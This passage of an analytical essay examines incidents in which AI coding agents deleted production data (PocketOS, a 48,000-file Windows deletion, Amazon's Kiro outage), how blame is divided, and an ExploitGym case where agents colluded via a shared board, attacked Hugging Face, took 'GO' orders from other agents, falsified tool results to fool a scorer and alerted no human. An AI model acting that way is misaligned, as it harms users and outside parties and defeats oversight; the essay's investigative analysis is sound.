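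They also disagree about whether Crane could have made a safer token. Crane called every Railway token "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, and wrote that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. An analysis from the technology publisher O'Reilly repeats this. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, and insists that "the right scope existed". If Railway offered these in April, Crane was wrong to say that no token could be limited to an environment.

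However, these limits control *where* a token works. Abdelwahab mentions finer control over *what* a program may do only in a separate system for outside apps. Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably for services that customers were using, so a token confined to production would have suited that job. That token could have protected PocketOS's other projects, but it might still have let the agent delete the production volume, and the database with it.

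Crane also wanted the API to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. The O'Reilly analysis disagrees, arguing that APIs exist so that programs can work without a person present, and that a customer who wants a person to approve each step has to build that. Railway's eventual remedy avoids this dispute by making API deletions final only after 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Automated jobs can continue, and customers have time to notice a bad deletion.

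### What would have prevented the loss

The table lists the main conditions behind the loss. The third column gives a judgment about what would probably have happened if that condition alone had been different.

| Condition | Who controlled it | Effect of changing it alone | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume without asking or checking | Anthropic through training, Cursor through its system prompt, PocketOS through its project rules | Prevented the loss | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor |
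| The command ran without a person's approval | Cursor provided the controls, PocketOS chose how to use them | Prevented the loss if the reviewer recognised the volume | No change reported |
| A long-lived token sat in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | Prevented the loss unless the agent found another token | Railway recommends a connection that uses short-lived tokens and keeps none on disk |
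| The token covered the whole account | Railway designed the options, PocketOS created the token | Prevented the loss only if the narrower token excluded production or deletion | Railway promised to make the choice clearer |
| The API deleted immediately | Railway | Limited the loss: PocketOS could have undone the deletion | API deletions now have a 48-hour delay |
| The deletion cascaded to the backups | Railway | Limited the loss: PocketOS could have restored a recent copy | Railway now delays the deletion of backups too |
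| PocketOS had no recent copy outside Railway's reach | PocketOS | Limited the loss to the data since that copy | No change reported |
| Railway could not quickly confirm that it could recover the data | Railway | Shortened the disruption | Crane asked for published recovery times; Railway's post offers none |

Several of these changes would have prevented the loss on their own, as Woods and Cook's account of accidents would predict. So showing that one party could have prevented the loss doesn't establish who caused it.

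Railway's completed repairs, the two delays, limit the damage after an agent has decided to delete something. They are good repairs because they work whatever the reason for the deletion and also protect customers from careless people and faulty scripts, but they cover only data on Railway.

The measures in the table that could have stopped the deletion might not have worked. A reviewer might have approved the command, since it showed only an identifier. Removing the token would have helped if the agent had then given up, but the O'Reilly analysis doubts that it would have. In that account, the agent had a limited token, looked for one with more access and found it, and the same thing had recently happened to one of the author's clients. Crane mentions only a credential mismatch, so it is not certain that the agent began with a limited token. But the agent did search for a token, and if it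 had not found one in that file, it could have found one in another. The analysis favours a sandbox, which restricts the files an agent can see, but acknowledges that this also makes the agent less useful.

Abdelwahab is too optimistic on this point. He recommends that agents connect through Railway's own server for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of actions, and writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That may be true of an agent that has no other route. But the agent at PocketOS used an old route that Railway had never designed for agents, and adding a safer one would not have stopped it while the token was still on the disk.

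### What the setup leaves unexplained

Railway's setup explains why the command succeeded, but not why the agent sent it. If Railway had made all its repairs a week earlier, the agent could still have sent the same command. PocketOS would have undone the deletion, and Crane might never have written about it.

It is puzzling that the agent searched for another credential when the one it had did not work. Coding agents read configuration files all the time, and if nothing in the file showed that the token was for domains, the agent could not have known what Crane meant it for. But Crane describes the file as completely unrelated to the task, and a cautious employee would have asked for a working credential.

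The deletion is harder to explain. If the agent did assume that deleting the volume would affect only staging, that explains why it expected no harm to customers. It does not explain why the agent thought it could delete even a staging volume, which Crane had not asked it to do either, or why it relied on the assumption when it could have looked the volume up first.

Abdelwahab remarks that a "next word predictor" will do what such a machine does, but this is equally true of a model that stops and asks for permission, so it does not explain what this one did. More usefully, he suggests that agents often lack a working sense of the difference between production and staging, and can issue a destructive command without registering that a business depends on the result. Ignorance is a somewhat plausible explanation, but the agent used the distinction fluently in its confession, so this may have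 been a case of inert knowledge, which an agent has but does not apply when it is needed.

The O'Reilly analysis goes further and claims that agents built on language models have no concept of causality and cannot predict what will happen. That is too strong, since Mythos 5 predicted the harm its malicious package could do on the real internet. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic had reduced the amount of reasoning its models do, to save money. It has no evidence for this, but rerunning the task with more reasoning allowed could test it.

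Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own observations of Opus 4.6. In the system card, a report released with the model, Anthropic described the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour as low and comparable to its predecessor's, but noted more "overly agentic behavior" when it operated a computer. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another Anthropic report, which describes the model taking risky actions without asking permission and mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use.

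The behavior observed in Anthropic's pilot closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. Crane's files and Railway's confusing token page had no part in the pilot, so they cannot fully explain the model's behavior with tokens. The observations do not show how often the model behaves this way, and Anthropic describes some of the related incidents as rare. They also cannot show that the same tendency affected the agent's actions on 24 April. But they make it hard to attribute those actions solely to one customer's setup.

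The reasoning that the model wrote before the deletion might settle more. Crane published the command and the confession without it. Replays could also help, if Cursor or Anthropic still has the records. An investigator could restart the agent at the credential mismatch and make one of these changes at a time:

- **Label the volume as production.** If the agent then leaves it alone, a false belief about the volume accounts for much of what happened.
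- **Note beside the token that it is only for managing domains.** If the agent uses it anyway, it was not simply unaware of the limit.
- **Leave the volume unlabelled but offer a harmless command that shows what it contains.** The share of runs in which the agent uses this command before deleting anything is a direct measure of whether it checks.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. Everything known about the case comes from the developer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relied on a Reddit post that is no longer online. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) both retell TechRadar's coverage. Antipov (2026),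 in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, links to the same post and states that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

The account is at least consistent. The deletion script's log counted 55,550 files, and the developer attributed 7,332 of them to an old test copy that was due for deletion, which leaves exactly 48,218. The mechanism is also plausible.

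By the developer's account, the project's software for analysing historical stock-options data needed 11 repairs. Claude Code was to copy the relevant files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten repairs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror.

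The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live project. Antipov explains that the script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted what it found in the linked folders. It also damaged the project's Git history. According to InternetUA, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer admitted to having no up-to-date copy on another server.

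As with PocketOS, the setup made the loss worse. Claude Code's built-in sandbox limits which files its commands can reach, but Antipov points out that it does not work on Windows without an additional Linux layer called WSL2. Readers on Reddit mostly blamed the developer for not keeping a recent backup elsewhere, which would have reduced the loss to an inconvenience.

Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse. This agent behaved better after the deletion. It addressed the developer by name, told them to stop and read its message, and said "I broke something". The script had already finished, so the warning came too late to prevent any of the loss, but the developer did not have to find the damage on their own.

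### A wrong picture and an unchecked one

Claude Code apparently took the 614 items for ordinary folders. If they had been, its script would have removed 7,332 unwanted files and left the project untouched. Clearing out the old mirror was a normal part of rebuilding it, so the agent had good reason to think it was allowed to delete those files. It behaved like a literal-minded machine, doing what would have been right if its picture of the situation had been correct, much as MCAS did when it acted on a false sensor reading.

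The agent at PocketOS also had a false picture of its situation, if its confession is accurate. But it had more reason to doubt that picture, and no instruction called for a deletion. It used a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume whose contents it had not looked at, all to fix a credential problem. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because the pharmacy misprinted the label makes a different kind of mistake from one who didn't read the label, even if both believed the dose was correct.

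The contrast is imperfect because Claude Code could have checked too. An ordinary Windows directory listing identifies junctions, and a trial run that only counted the files would have found more than seven times as many as the old copy held. If a check takes time *c* and a wrong deletion wastes time *L*, the check is worthwhile when the chance of being wrong is greater than *c* ÷ *L*. For a one-minute check against 30 hours of one person's time, that threshold is 1 in 1,800. The actual loss at PocketOS was greater because every rental business lost time as well. Neither agent had grounds to be confident enough to skip the check. Still, a link that looks like a folder is easier to overlook than the fact that nobody asked for a deletion.

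The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Better information should prevent the September deletion. A tool that warns about junctions would be enough, as would a deletion command that doesn't follow them, and a model that learned to check for junctions would be safer on every Windows machine. At PocketOS, a label on the volume might have saved the database, but an agent that acts on guesses will make a different guess next time, about something nobody thought to label. The fix there is to train the agent not to act on guesses, or to require a person's approval before it can take irreversible actions.

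They also call for different tests. An investigator can test the explanation of the September case by telling the agent about the junctions and seeing whether it writes a safer script. The same kind of test could mislead at PocketOS. If an agent spares a volume marked "production", this shows that it responds to a warning, but it does not show whether the agent would look for one. The replay with the unlabelled volume is therefore the most informative of the three. It also covers a possibility between ignorance and indifference, in which an agent does not know about a harm because it did not try to find out.

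A third group of deletions has been described in a way that settles this question too early. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most happened when the user had given OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model then tried to point HOME, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is, to a temporary folder, and deleted the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux names both a fault in the model and a condition in the setup, which most accounts don't do. But by calling the model's part an "honest mistake", he groups these deletions with the September case without explaining, in the quoted statement, whether the model had any sign that HOME still pointed to the user's own files.

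New records could also change how the two main cases compare. If PocketOS's logs showed that the agent looked up the volume and Railway's tools wrongly listed it under staging, the agent would have acted on bad data, much as MCAS did. If Claude Code had created the junctions itself in one of the ten earlier jobs, or had seen them in a listing, its misunderstanding would be harder to excuse. An investigator would then have to find out whether the scaffolding had dropped that information from the agent's context or the agent had failed to use it.

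## What does each party gain by blaming the agent, the user or the settings?

PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway were separate companies, and each could point to something another had done. Four months earlier, Amazon had an outage involving its own coding agent, servers and engineer. It still had to decide whether to blame the engineer, the engineer's access or the agent, which it wanted to sell.

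### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service that helps Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers track their cloud spending went down in part of mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". The table combines Amazon's public reply with the newspaper's account and further company statements, as reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

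| | Financial Times | Amazon | Safeguards added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's part | Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment | A "coincidence"; any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem | No change to Kiro reported |
| Access | Agents had the same permissions as their operators | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" | Amazon mentions "numerous" safeguards but names few |
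| Approval | Engineers did not need a second person's approval | Kiro requests authorisation by default | Mandatory peer review for production access; staff training |
| Extent | 13 hours; a second outage involved another Amazon agent | One service in one region; no second event affected AWS | |

The two accounts are mostly compatible. If Kiro deleted the environment using permissions it should not have had, the outage required both the deletion and the permissions. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

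Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same role could have caused the outage, but that does not show that a person would have. An engineer working on the same problem might have looked for a smaller repair first. To support the words "not AI", Amazon would have to show that the agent's choice made no difference, but it has not published the task or the logs. The newspaper's account relies on anonymous sources, who may have wanted to protect colleagues or to criticise the company's push for AI tools.

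### What "user error" leaves out

"User error" is an old-view label because it attributes the outage to a person and stops there. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, but not who had granted them, so it is unclear whether the error was the engineer's or that of whoever defined the role. Either way, the label explains no more than the phrase "poor decisions", which Dekker objected to in aviation reports.

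"Misconfigured access controls" goes one step further back but still leaves the causes of the misconfiguration unexplained. An investigator would ask why the role was so broad, why nobody had noticed, and why the agent received all of its operator's permissions. Pressure from the blunt end may also have contributed. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI at least once a week. An industry analyst told TechTarget that developers under strain to deliver faster give AI "a bit too much latitude". Neither report establishes that the engineer in December felt such pressure, and investigators who stopped at "user error" would not find out whether he or she did.

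Amazon blamed user error, but it responded with mandatory peer review, which changes the conditions for every engineer. The new view favours this kind of remedy. The Decoder considers the new safeguards hard to reconcile with a simple user error. They suggest that one engineer had been able to change a live system alone, which managers could have prevented. But they are not evidence against Amazon's claim that the cause was "not AI", because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's.

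Amazon used the phrase again in March 2026, after several failures of its retail website. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about the failures. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a "user error" to have a broader impact than it should have. This explanation at least mentions the systems as well as the user. The deletion may have been a correction or an attempt to protect the company's AI tools.

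### The cheapest explanation for each party

When separate organisations fill these roles, each has an explanation that costs it little.

| Party | Convenient explanation | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The deployment gave the agent too much access | Why did the model use the access in that way? |
| Tool vendor | The user chose the settings or approved the action | Were the defaults and approval requests adequate? |
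| Infrastructure provider | The agent misbehaved, or the customer exposed a credential | Why could one command do so much damage? |
| Deploying company | The supplier's agent failed, or an employee made a mistake | Who decided to use the agent, and under what pressure? |
| User | The agent ignored its instructions | What access did the user grant, and were there warnings? |

AWS gave the tool vendor's explanation when it said that Kiro "puts developers in control" and that users have to configure which actions it can take. A deploying company may prefer to emphasise either the machine or the human. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that institutions can deflect scrutiny by claiming that the algorithm made the decision. In their main example, though, the company has good reason to emphasise the humans, because it is accused of automating its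 denials. In 2023 families of dead patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm it knew had a 90 percent error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

Users sometimes blame themselves even when blaming the agent would be more convenient. Nolan describes how Claude Code erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live database, which held years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev, who later recovered the data, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes.

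A motive for giving an explanation is not evidence that the explanation is false. Amazon had an interest in blaming access controls, but the access controls may well have been misconfigured. The motive is a reason to ask for the logs and the role's settings, and to examine what the explanation leaves out.

### The moral crumple zone

Amazon's explanation resembles a pattern that Elish found in accidents with automated systems (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

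One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The official report listed the system's feedback, the crew's responses and their training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was beginning to replace the sensors.

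Elish acknowledges that the Air France pilots had enough information to react, and that the operators at Three Mile Island made that accident worse. She objects to blame concentrating on the nearest human when designers, managers and regulators also had control. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The operators could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

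The engineer at Amazon fits this pattern only partly. Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked for approval before it acted. If it did, the engineer may have approved the deletion, and if not, somebody had changed the default setting. Either way, a human had some control. But approving an agent's actions can be a weak form of control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot and who is blamed for missing a dangerous recommendation.

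### When the model absorbs the blame

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, reverses Elish's argument. When people say that a model "went rogue", the model becomes the crumple zone, and the people who trained and deployed it escape attention. Singhal traces a model's conduct to four sources: its training data, people's rankings of its outputs, the principles its developer wrote for it, and the thresholds that determine which safeguards surround it. In an example borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour, a speed bump continues to enforce an engineer's instruction to slow down after the engineer has gone home. A trained model similarly carries other people's judgments, so Singhal holds that its failures belong to them too. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because somebody has installed a conscience in its most visible component.

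This is a good reason to examine what shaped the model, but the model's judgment may still be a distinct point of failure. Teachers, textbooks and colleagues shape a nurse's judgment, yet she may be the only nurse on the ward who would give a particular dose. Singhal's argument supports this objection. The paper says that a model's conscience has "a single point of failure", because a flaw in any of its sources can reach every deployment at once. It also accepts that training can produce behaviour no contributor expected. In one experiment it cites, GPT-4o gave malicious advice in response to unrelated questions after researchers trained it on a narrow set of insecure computer code. The data caused the fault, but the fault was then in the model and would be present in any setup.

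Singhal also argues that going rogue is not a property of the model, since the same behaviour can break one company's policy and comply with another's. Whether behaviour counts as "rogue" does depend on the policy, but a tendency to delete things without checking them is a property of the model under any policy, and researchers can measure it.

The paper is stronger on who decides what counts as safe. Developers choose which risks to test for, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient. Singhal wants incident reports to state who made these decisions, as well as what the model did. Amazon explained neither in its reply to the Financial Times.

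### How people divide blame

Experiments suggest that people's judgments depend heavily on how an account describes the AI's part. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories about bank accounts being hacked. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

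| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The human asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI asks for money and the human chooses hacking | About 25 | 94 |

Participants blamed the AI more than the human when it had chosen the means, but they blamed a human even more for making the same choice. In another version, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests. Blame for the user fell, while blame for the AI hardly changed. When they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out as directed, participants blamed the tool (79) more than the model (70). Blame for the user dropped from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. People may therefore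 put more blame on the part closest to the damage, even when another part did the planning.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 participants judged a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants held a human member 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as that human. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI has less autonomy.

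These stories left it unclear which team member had caused the mistake, whereas Carro and Lagnado specified what the AI had chosen. Both sets of results plausibly show that people blame an AI when they learn that it made the harmful choice, and otherwise tend to blame the human. If so, Kiro's reputation depended a good deal on whether readers accepted that Kiro had "decided" to delete the environment or, as Amazon put it, that this was "not an AI autonomy issue".

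Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested what happens when people cannot assign fault to the AI. They gave 199 American mock jurors two stories each. In one story, a restaurant owner asks an agent to fix a slow website, and the agent deletes a neighbour's business data from the server they share. About 36 percent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In a story about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had each initially assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company that deployed the AI, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI.

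| What the juror did with the AI's 15 percent | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Scaled up the other shares | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Moved blame to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The second juror in effect divided each remaining share by 0.85, so they added up to 100 again. The third changed the split much more and even reduced the deployer's share. After allowing for scaling, Nguyen and colleagues found that blame had moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases, or 27 percent. They also report a figure of 73 percent, but it includes the jurors who only scaled up the shares, and it is based on the assumption that all the AI's blame should go to the deployer. Even the lower figure may include ordinary changes of mind, because no comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI still available to blame.

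These results complicate the proposal to treat public blame of AI as a diagnostic signal. Killoran and Park, who proposed it, sort such blame into three kinds. "Ignorance" (the public's, not the agent's) suggests that the system is hard to understand, "diminished control" that people could not overrule it, and "condemnation" that it broke a shared norm. A complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" gives an investigator something specific to check. But the amount of blame is a poor guide to causes if it changes when a story includes a developer or describes the same AI as two parts.

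### Explaining an outage and paying for it

A jury's percentages of fault must add up to 100, but causes do not divide this way, because Kiro's choice and the broad permissions may both have been necessary for the outage.

Courts also need a defendant who can pay. American law does not treat an AI as a legal person, so liability must fall on people or companies, and states differ in how they divide it. Suppose a customer loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 10 percent of the fault to the customer, 20 percent to the company that deployed the agent, and 70 percent to a user who has no money. The rules that Nguyen and colleagues describe lead to very different payments.

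| Rule | What the customer recovers |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share, and the customer's share is deducted | $20,000 |
| The customer can collect both defendants' shares from either one (joint and several liability) | $90,000 |
| A customer with any fault recovers nothing (contributory negligence) | $0 |

The events and the jury's findings are the same in all three rows. The payment depends on a policy choice about who should bear the loss when the user cannot pay or the customer was partly at fault.

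A company can also owe damages without having been careless itself. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, so calling an outage "user error" would not by itself protect Amazon from a customer's claim if the user was its own engineer. The label helps Kiro's reputation more than Amazon's legal position. Under strict product liability, a producer can be liable for a defective product without proof of negligence. The European Union's revised directive treats AI systems as products and applies to those released from 9 December 2026.

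Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but she expects those perceptions to influence the law through news coverage and accident reports. She adds that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights. A user who reacts as Grigorev did may accept the whole loss before anyone has examined the agent.

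## When does blaming the setup hide a fault in the agent?

A user who accepts all the blame leaves the agent unexamined. An investigator who applies the new view carefully can do the same, because the new view assumes motives that fit pilots and nurses much better than a trained model.

### Doing the best they can

*The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* describes errors as a by-product of "people doing the best they can" in systems with hidden weaknesses. Dekker uses this premise to tell investigators to keep looking if their explanation still depends on negligence, complacency or people "not motivated to try hard enough".

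Investigators have good reasons to presume good intent in people. A pilot who crashes usually dies with the passengers. Airlines and hospitals select their staff, train them for years and watch them work. Investigators also know from their own lives that hardly anyone wants to kill a patient. Harold Shipman was an exception, but an investigator who presumes good intent will rarely be far wrong.

These reasons do not apply to a language model. It does not share the danger its actions pose to people. Its goals come partly from training, which rewards whatever the developer's tests measure, and those tests may measure the wrong thing. Because it learned to write from people, it can also sound like a conscientious colleague regardless of how it tends to act. Presuming that a model has bad goals would be equally unfounded. Whether its goals are good is an open question, and the answer may differ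 between versions.

Dekker's advice to keep looking can therefore mislead. Suppose the evidence suggests that an agent knew of a limit and gave it little weight. An investigator who treats this as an unfinished explanation will go on to examine the credentials, the instructions and the monitoring. Those nearly always have faults, and the final report may describe only them and leave out how the agent treated the limit.

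### One act, two explanations

An investigator shows that an act made sense locally by finding beliefs and goals that would make it sensible. This shows that the act was coherent, but a coherent act can still come from bad goals, as when a burglar waits until the house is empty.

A simple model shows why a reconstruction cannot by itself separate ignorance from indifference. Suppose an agent goes ahead whenever *g* > *w* × *p* × *h*, where *g* is what the act gains for its task, *w* is the weight it gives to harm, *p* is how likely it thinks the harm is, and *h* is the size of the possible harm. Ignorance (a low *p*) and indifference (a low *w*) can then lead to the same act. Language models do not literally calculate this, but the same problem arises with them.

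Let *g* be 1 and *h* be 100. An agent that gives harm its full weight (*w* = 1) but thinks it only 0.5 percent likely will go ahead, because 1 × 0.005 × 100 is 0.5, which is less than *g*. An agent that is certain of the harm but gives it a weight of 0.005 will also go ahead, because the total is the same. The first agent is ignorant and the second is indifferent, in a sense that requires no feelings, but their logs could be identical. If somebody tells both agents that the harm is certain, only the first will stop.

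Indifference can also cause ignorance, because it raises the chance of error at which a check seems worthwhile. If a check takes time *c* and a wrong deletion would lose other people time *L*, an agent that gives their loss full weight will check when the chance of error is above *c* ÷ *L*. An agent that gives their loss a weight of *w*, below 1, will check only above *c* ÷ (*wL*). If the check takes one minute and a wrong deletion would lose 30 hours, giving the loss a hundredth of its full weight raises the threshold from 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 18. An agent that skips the check for this reason may truthfully say that it did not know what it was deleting.

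Four observations help to distinguish the two explanations:

| Question | Favours ignorance | Favours indifference | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the limit in the agent's context? | It was missing, or the scaffolding had removed it | It was there, close to the decision | Thousands of other lines can bury a limit |
| Did the agent mention the limit before acting? | It wrote that the act was allowed, and had some reason to think so | It acknowledged the limit and went ahead | Models leave things out of their written reasoning |
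| Was a cheap check available? | There was none, or the agent checked and got a false answer | The agent skipped a check that would have taken seconds | An overconfident agent also skips checks |
| Did it report what it did? | It raised the alarm when it saw the harm | It concealed the act | It may have had nobody to tell |

Claude Code looks better than the PocketOS agent on the last question, because it raised the alarm about its deletion itself, while the PocketOS agent explained itself after Crane asked. The second question is usually the most informative. An agent that writes down a limit and then crosses it knew about the limit. Inert knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, since the agent recalled the limit when it mattered.

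### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

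Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied the records at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

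Local rationality explains much of this. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets may be impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. The agents were stuck, and some had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

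Many of the agents had also worked out their flags without solving their tasks, but they had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. METR used an AI classifier to identify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents.

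MCAS also acted on false information, but that information concerned the danger itself. The agents were wrong about the scorer, which explains why attacking Hugging Face seemed useful to them but not why they thought it was permitted. If somebody had corrected their belief about the scorer, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone and submitted answers obtained by cheating.

#### What the agents knew

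The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. In the transcripts METR scanned for this purpose, agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was unintended, so ignorance of the limit cannot explain what those agents did. METR found none in these transcripts that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

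Others may have misunderstood who could give them permission. METR's classifier found that 25 of the 100 agents had joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because nobody had authorised it to harm Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed, writing "GO authorization arrived!" This is more like Opus 4.7's assumption that its target was part of the exercise than like indifference. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, which may have made it too ready to accept instructions from other agents.

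Some agents refused. METR found one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another that kept its unauthorised access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, and the other agent complied. OpenAI quotes two more that declined, one of which called the activity "clearly unethical".

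These refusals show that the setup did not force every agent to attack. The vetoed email also suggests that the agents cared about some limits, since agents involved in breaking into a company's servers still would not deceive one of its users. They may have weighed some limits much more heavily than others.

The share of agents that refused is hard to estimate. METR reports that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and that more than 90 percent of them soon joined the attack. But those agents had already spent hours among others that were trying to cheat, and an agent that left early because it objected might not appear in the count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board.

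#### What they reported and concealed

METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none alerted anyone. One noted that there was no user to notify, which was a gap in the setup. But these agents belonged to a group that had found ways to contact one another and reach another company's servers, and METR saw no attempt to find a way to report the attack.

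The agents did try to conceal some things. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain tool results that an agent had falsified, though METR found only small tests of such falsification. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found little reasoning about hiding from people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's count, unless METR received different records.

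### What six days could establish

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, but they could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. This meant they could not replay its decisions with one fact changed. The transcripts strongly suggest that many agents knew about the limit and gave it little weight, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested this on the model responsible for most of the attack.

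The evidence about what the agents knew comes mainly from scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, and the researchers had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. They had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. This bias would tend to make the agents look better than they were, so it is unlikely to explain the finding that they knowingly broke their limits.

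The inquiry's terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Both questions are essential for deciding whether the fault was in the model. METR had proposed a broader kind of inquiry the day before it agreed to these terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

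### Was it a failure of engineering?

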